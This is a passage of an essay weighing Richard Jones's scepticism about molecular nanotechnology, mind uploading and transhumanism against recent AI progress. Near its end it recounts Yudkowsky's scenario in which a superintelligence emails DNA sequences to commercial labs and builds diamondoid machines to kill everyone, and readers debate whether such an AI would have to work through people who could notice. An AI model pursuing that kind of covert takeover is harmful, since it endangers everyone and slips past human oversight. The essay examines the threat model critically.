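Cryonics, freezing a brain until the necessary technology exists, might get round the time limit. Jones accepts that tissue kept at −192°C would stay much the same indefinitely, but he doubts that the important molecular detail would survive the interval between death and freezing, or the freezing itself. If averages are enough, less of that detail matters, so his doubt about cryonics is the weakest part of his confident prediction. Prisco, a transhumanist, nevertheless agrees that uploading is very unlikely to arrive in time for anyone now alive. He expects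 it in the time of "our grandchildren, or theirs".

Jones's argument that uploading may be impossible in principle is far more speculative, and he offers it "only very tentatively". Random collisions help proteins change shape, so a simulation of proteins must include randomness, which a computer would normally imitate with a formula. Jones suspects that the brain's randomness is more fundamental, and he traces it to the van der Waals force, a weak attraction between molecules that arises from quantum fluctuations. He borrows the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's suggestion that some quantum states have survived undisturbed since the beginning of the universe and that nobody could know or copy them. If those states affect molecules in the brain, no simulation could predict exactly what a person would do. Jones does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

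A reader of the post pointed out that, even if all this is true, it only restricts the kind of hardware an upload could run on. Prisco agrees and says engineers would then have to build hardware with the necessary quantum properties. Exact prediction also seems too strict a test. Nobody can predict precisely what an old friend will say next, and a simulation with artificial randomness might still be recognisably that friend.

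Uploading is a separate matter from machine intelligence, so Jones could be right about the brain's molecules and still be wrong about superintelligence. Chess programs beat grandmasters without simulating a brain. Hanson even expected uploads to matter because he doubted that programmers could write a general artificial intelligence by hand.

### Transhumanism as a belief system

Jones feared that his technical objections had had little effect, and he also examined why the ideas appealed to people. The e-book's chapter on the origins of transhumanism grew out of the essay *Transhumanism has never been modern*. In it he traces one line of descent through left-wing British scientists between the world wars. J. D. Bernal, a Marxist with a Catholic upbringing, imagined in 1929 that humanity might end by "resolving itself entirely into light". Another line runs through Russia, where the nineteenth-century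 philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov wanted science to gather the scattered atoms of the dead and bring them back to life. Fyodorov influenced the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. Jones connects both lines to a medieval Christian belief in a coming age of plenty on Earth, and especially to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who taught that history would pass through three predetermined ages.

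Jones thinks the most harmful part of this inheritance is technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a set course whatever people choose. He argues that people who consider progress inevitable have less reason to work for it. He also denies that technology is a single thing advancing at a single speed. Computing has improved very quickly, but that does not mean healthcare or clean energy will do the same. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's habit of extending the trend in computing to everything else. It also means that the failure of one technology, such as Drexler's, is weak evidence that another will fail.

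The futurist David Wood replied in the comments that determinists are a vocal minority. He said that the better transhumanist writers, such as Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, discuss possibilities and dangers, and that the movement's own FAQ contains no guarantees about the future. Prisco (2015), in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, accepts most of Jones's history and agrees that transhumanism is essentially religious, but he sides with Wood about determinism. He says that Jones mistakes the plans of transhumanists like him for predictions. He also defends wishful thinking on the grounds that it keeps a swimmer going when the shore is far away, provided the swimmer also swims, and Jones responded by asking which direction they should swim in.

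Jones conceded that Wood had a point, but said he was interested in the movement's influence on the wider culture, where Kurzweil sells far more books than the subtler writers. That is a fair reason to criticise Kurzweil, but judging whether superintelligence is possible requires answering the best arguments for it, even if few people read them.

The religious history cannot settle that question either. People dreamed of flying for centuries before anyone built an aeroplane, and Jones says that many good ideas came from religious thinking. A belief's origin can explain why people might accept it on thin evidence, which is a reason to check the evidence carefully. Jones responds to promised technologies with "show me", and sceptics who ask for evidence also have to examine it when it is provided.

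The e-book's last chapter draws on Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who writes the blog Amor Mundi. Carrico argues that transhumanism flatters the rich by telling them that the future belongs to them. Jones builds on this argument, suggesting that transhumanism could be called the "state religion" of Californian capitalism. But he is more hopeful than Carrico about technology itself. His grandmother grew up in rural North Wales without electricity or much healthcare, and he has no doubt that his own life is better than hers.

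Jones also worries that exciting forecasts influence which fields receive research funding, which he calls an "economy of promises". Neuroscientists who build computer models of the brain benefit when Kurzweil promises uploading, without having to promise it themselves. Jones would rather see more experimental work on the causes of diseases such as Alzheimer's. The effect on funding is plausible, but he gives no figures for how much money has moved. Prisco objects to the word "distort" because citizens in a democracy are entitled to influence what their governments fund, and he thinks a little money for speculative research is well spent.

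In his Soft Machines review of Becker's *More Everything Forever*, Jones wrote that in the twenty years since the Foresight meeting, the dot-com millionaires had given way to believers with hundreds of billions of dollars, and the congressmen to a vice-president. He accepted Becker's conclusion that some of the world's richest men hold beliefs that are "frankly unhinged" and are spending on a huge scale because of them. Some of them do talk this way, but companies also build data centres because they expect customers to pay for AI, and Jones himself thinks AI could transform internet search, advertising and programming. Much of the spending could make sense to an investor who doesn't believe in the singularity.

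Becker's book has also drawn a furious response from the astronomer Milan Ćirković. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) argues that Becker cannot call superintelligence an impossible fantasy and also demand heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. Ćirković says, rightly, that whether superintelligence is possible is an empirical question. But a government might reasonably regulate a doomed project if the attempt itself did harm. The objection hardly applies to Jones, who does not say that superintelligence is impossible.

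### What Jones says about AI itself

Jones has written much less about machine intelligence than about nanotechnology or the brain. In the essay on which the e-book's history chapter is based, he lists three transhumanist predictions: Drexler's nanotechnology, the defeat of ageing, and superhuman AI, said to be "both inevitable and imminent" because of Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip. He says he is sceptical of all three on technical grounds, but the e-book's technical chapters deal with nanotechnology and mind uploading. When a commenter on the essay worried about being wiped out by a brain-like quantum AI, Jones replied that this was not at the top of his list of dangers and left his reasons for another time.

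Becker holds that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot grow into a conscious machine with aims of its own, and that their apparent consciousness is an illusion, like seeing Elvis Presley's face in burnt toast. In his review of Becker, Jones describes himself as perhaps less dismissive. He expects AI to have large economic effects, but judges it to be still a long way from the "omnipotent universal oracle" implied by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

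Jones agrees with Becker that the meaning of AGI has shifted. A decade earlier, he says, people would have taken it to include superintelligence, independent agency and some form of consciousness. Becker reports a newer definition, a machine that can reproduce any economically productive human activity, which Jones finds vague and much weaker. It is weaker as a claim about minds, but it may be strong enough for Kurzweil's forecast, because economically productive activities include designing chips and doing AI research. A machine that could do those things could help build its successor whether or not it was conscious.

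## Does the comparison with nanotechnology hold for AI?

Jones's work suggests an argument against trusting forecasts about AI. The people who expected superintelligence also expected molecular nanotechnology, and they put dates on both. The nanotechnology has not arrived, so we should trust their dates for AI less. Jones never states the argument this directly, though many of his readers will draw that conclusion. On his blog, Soft Machines, he asks whether the lack of nanotechnology means that the singularity must be delayed, but he mostly discusses whether AI could produce the nanotechnology.

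### How the forecasts turned out

The two groups of forecasters overlapped. Kurzweil predicted dates for both technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, in 1999 published an over-optimistic date for molecular nanotechnology. Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration planned to have many tips doing mechanosynthesis in parallel by 2023 and nanofactories on the market by 2030. Drexler and Phoenix were more careful. In the mid-2010s, they told the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy that a powerful version of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. That agreement never came, so their forecast did not fail as Kurzweil's did.

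| Kurzweil's forecast | Expected | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 | about 2020 | Missed: a $700 graphics card launched that year did about 3 × 10¹³ |
| Working models of every brain region | mid-2020s | Missed |
| Full molecular nanotechnology | about 2025 | Missed by a very long way |
| Human-level AI | about 2029 | Not yet due |
| The singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

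Kurzweil's computing forecast was off by a factor of more than 200, or about eight years at his rate of one doubling a year. The other two misses are more interesting because AI has come a long way without the brain models or nanotechnology he expected to speed it up. He could still be roughly right about the date of human-level AI despite being wrong about how it would come about.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann offered an explanation for this pattern in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), published in the same IEEE Spectrum report as Jones's 2008 article. He argued that believers in the singularity had taken the growth curve of computer chips and applied it to nanotechnology, biology and the study of the mind. He pointed out that Moore's law had held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums on meeting it. Nobody had a plan like that for diamond gears. But AI runs on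 chips, so it benefited directly from the one trend that Kurzweil had good evidence for.

### Eighteen carbon atoms

Drexler's route has finally produced experimental results, the best of them from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company. Freitas and Merkle co-authored its papers, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* connects the work to their two decades of theory.

The exact arrangement of atoms at the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope is hard to control. CBN's researchers invert the usual set-up by scattering upright molecules over a silicon surface and lowering a second, flat-ended piece of silicon towards them. Each molecule then acts as a tip with a known structure for building on the flat piece of silicon. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) used the method to pull a single hydrogen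 atom off a chosen spot.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues went on to add carbon in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). Their molecule is a version of adamantane, the diamond-like cage, with a germanium atom at one corner that holds a pair of carbon atoms. The researchers first use voltage pulses to knock two hydrogen atoms off the building site, leaving two reactive silicon atoms. They line up the carbon pair, set the voltage to zero and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres, about a third the length of a bond in diamond. The carbon bonds to the silicon. When the researchers pull the surfaces apart, the bond to the germanium breaks and the carbon pair stays in place.

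This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, 18 atoms in all. They also added a second pair to a pair already in place, which gave a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. Building two of these chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. The chance that all four work is

0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70.

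That is good for eight atoms, but with a 93% success rate per step, a run of a hundred steps would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. Anything much larger will therefore need a reliable way to correct mistakes.

The experiment also bears out Jones's complaint that Drexler's supporters relied too much on theory. Cowie and colleagues' calculations on simplified molecules make the carbon's bond to germanium slightly stronger than its bond to silicon, at 5.20 electronvolts against 5.14. On those figures alone, the carbon might well have come away with the tool, but in the laboratory it nearly always stayed behind.

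Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same kind of molecule on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a similar tool with carbon in place of the germanium, to strengthen the bond that had been breaking. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms. They also removed a stray atom left by an earlier step, a first small example of error correction.

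These results largely answer Moriarty's 2004 objection that nobody had demonstrated even one of the necessary bond-making steps. Moriarty later joined Freitas and Merkle's project and attempted mechanosynthesis on diamond, but gave up after about ten months because the surface was so hard to image. He moved to silicon, which CBN also builds on. Nobody has yet made a piece of diamond or a gear this way.

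Rintamaki (2024), who is sympathetic to Drexler, lists five milestones in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. CBN has reached the first and started on the second. Drexler's design for an assembler arm has about four million atoms, and he wanted each device to perform more than a million operations a second. Cowie and colleagues stop to take an image after every 50-picometre step. The questions Jones raised about friction, motors and pumps are still as open as they were in 2005, because there is still no machine to test.

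CBN's funding is evidence against the usual story that nobody ever paid for this research. The Canadian government promised C$40 million towards a C$220 million project (*Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019). The project's total cost was roughly US$170 million, close to the US$150 million over ten years that Jones had told Open Philanthropy would significantly expand the field. Freitas and Merkle can fairly say that experiments began to succeed once somebody funded them, and Jones that several years of work on this scale have produced patterns of a few dozen atoms at most.

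### Soft machines and the help they get from AI

Soft nanotechnology has advanced much further, and billions of covid vaccine doses have used one form of it. In these vaccines, particles carry the messenger RNA, and some of their fatty molecules gain a positive charge in acid and lose it in blood. In the factory, acid makes these molecules stick to the RNA, and the particle assembles itself without anyone having to place individual molecules. After a cell takes in the particle, acid inside the cell charges the molecules again, which helps the RNA escape.

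Feringa's motors are still at the laboratory stage. Light twists a double bond in the molecule roughly half a turn, then heat pushes two bulky groups past each other so the molecule can't easily turn back. The second step depends on the same thermal jostling that Drexler's designs have to resist. Seeman's DNA structures have led to devices that attack tumours in mice. Jones admits neither approach has reached mass use, and that the DNA method works only with a narrow range of materials.

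Building a soft machine that walks is also slow work. Xinhua's *Scientists in Australia reveal first artificial protein motor capable of directional movement* (July 2026) describes Tumbleweed, a protein motor that took two decades to build. It has three feet that grip particular sequences on a DNA track, and researchers move it by changing the chemicals around it. It travels about 100 nanometres, or about six steps, at a nanometre a second, while kinesin, a natural motor protein, moves at several hundred nanometres a second. The team assembled Tumbleweed from existing protein parts, so it is not evidence of what AI can do.

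AI has made the difference in protein design. In October 2026 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design and the chipmaker NVIDIA released RFD4-Proteina, a model that works out a protein's sequence and shape together with the molecules it has to interact with. According to UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026), the model's designs succeed five to ten times as often as those of earlier models on computational benchmarks, and laboratory tests confirmed that its proteins behave as intended. One doctoral student used it to design an enzyme that breaks down a pesticide in a few days of work. The enzyme performed many times better than his previous best, which had taken months.

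David Baker, who directs the institute and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, says in an interview, *‘I think the only limit is our imagination’* (Ireland, 2026), that his field is "on the cusp" of designing proteins that burn fuel to do mechanical work. His group already has a protein that holds two receptor molecules together until another molecule arrives, then abruptly changes shape and releases them. Baker also doubts that designers will do better than nature where evolution has had a billion years to perfect something, which is much the same point Jones has been making against Drexler for twenty years.

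So AI is speeding up at least the design part of the route that Jones favours. His doubts about AI's usefulness concerned Drexler's machines, and AI is making progress even there. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

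### AI's own record

AI has progressed much more over the same period. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is about sixteen times the earlier score, though more than half of the projects still fell below a professional standard.

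In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) recounts the story. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

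Kurzweil's forecast depends on machines that help to build better machines. The best evidence so far on whether AI does this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its previous pace, with 80% of the current speed-up tentatively attributed to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

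Jones left open whether progress will keep accelerating or level off. A doubling does not settle this, because it would occur early on in either case. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the coming year. This mildly supports Kurzweil, but a year is a short time in a forecast that runs to 2045.

AI models look less capable when tested on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the marks and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. Jones's judgement that AI is a long way from an all-knowing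 oracle still looks sound.

### Why the two cases came apart

AI researchers had working systems to improve. A mediocre translation program or chatbot is still useful to somebody, so each generation brought in money and its makers could learn what to fix. A diamond gear that is nearly right is useless, and Drexler's supporters had not built any. Their organisations were also tiny before CBN. Open Philanthropy found that the Foresight Institute had an income of about $814,000 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. The American government was then spending about $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology, but had no focused programme for Drexler's kind.

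The physics is different too. Jones's case against diamond machinery is about heat, friction and sticky surfaces, and chip designers deal with those problems before any AI software runs. His case against mind uploading does not apply to AI either, because AI runs on hardware with the digital abstraction layer that he finds missing in the brain. If he is right about that difference, AI should be easier to achieve than uploading.

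People also find mistakes much faster in software. A computer can check a proof, and programmers can test a new model on thousands of tasks in a day. CBN's researchers have to run their experiments in a vacuum a few degrees above absolute zero and inspect the results a few atoms at a time.

In 2005, readers had little besides Kurzweil's curves to go on, and his failure with nanotechnology is a good reason to distrust those curves but a poor reason to distrust a measured score. His record still counts against him where nobody can measure anything yet, as with the machine intelligence he forecast for 2045. Epoch's results also call for caution, because a model can do very well on tidy problems and disappoint at a job, much as Drexler's machines looked better in calculations than anyone could make them in a laboratory.

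### From intelligence to control of matter

The part of Jones's argument that applies best to AI is his claim that intelligence alone does not give control of the physical world. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing.

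A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If design takes a fraction p of a project's time and AI makes design s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If design takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. Even instant design would only double the project's speed. The formula assumes that testing takes as long as before, which may be too pessimistic. If designs succeed five times as often, as UW Medicine reports its new model's do on benchmarks, a laboratory has fewer failures to test. AI could also run robotic laboratories, but people would have to build them first.

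People who worry about AI have argued over this step for years, usually under the name "diamondoid bacteria", which comes from Yudkowsky. In his scenario, a superintelligence works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories. It has the resulting proteins mixed into something like an artificial ribosome, which builds better tools, and those tools build diamondoid machines that kill everyone. He offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and expected a real one to think of something better.

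In 2023 a computational physicist reviewed the research behind the scenario in a post on an online forum and found that nearly all of the Nanofactory Collaboration's published work was theoretical. In one of its simulations, a germanium tool failed to leave its pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface four times out of five, although it succeeded every time in a later simulation. Tools would also stick together if they touched. The physicist guessed that at the current rate Drexler's machines were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. AI would help, but an accurate quantum simulation can take days or weeks, and people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why experiments failed.

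Some of the arguments on both sides are now out of date. The physicist thought the field was more or less dead when CBN had already been working on it for years. That is a little worrying, because the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed had thought a close observer was very unlikely to be surprised by a sudden advance, barring a secret crash programme. Meanwhile, the first step of Yudkowsky's story has largely happened, as the AI program AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins. Two of its creators shared the Nobel Prize with Baker. But AlphaFold is nowhere near a superintelligence, and the later steps have not followed from it.

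Several readers replied to the physicist that the danger never depended on nanotechnology, since engineered bacteria could kill people without containing any diamond. One reader compared the scenario to a warning that a saboteur will sink a ship, for example by blowing up the boilers, and argued that proving the boilers safe does not make the ship safe. Another answered that if the boilers had been everyone's favourite example for years, finding them safe ought to reduce the alarm at least somewhat.

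Both readers have a point, but the reply about bacteria is the better answer to the narrow question of whether AI could be dangerous without molecular nanotechnology. However, it gives up part of what made Yudkowsky's story frightening, which was that the machine needed almost nobody's help and left no time to react. An AI that has to work through laboratories, factories and the people who run them would need longer and would give those people more chances to notice. How much longer depends on how far AI can shorten the testing, and there is so far little evidence about that beyond surveys and a few fast-moving fields such as protein design.
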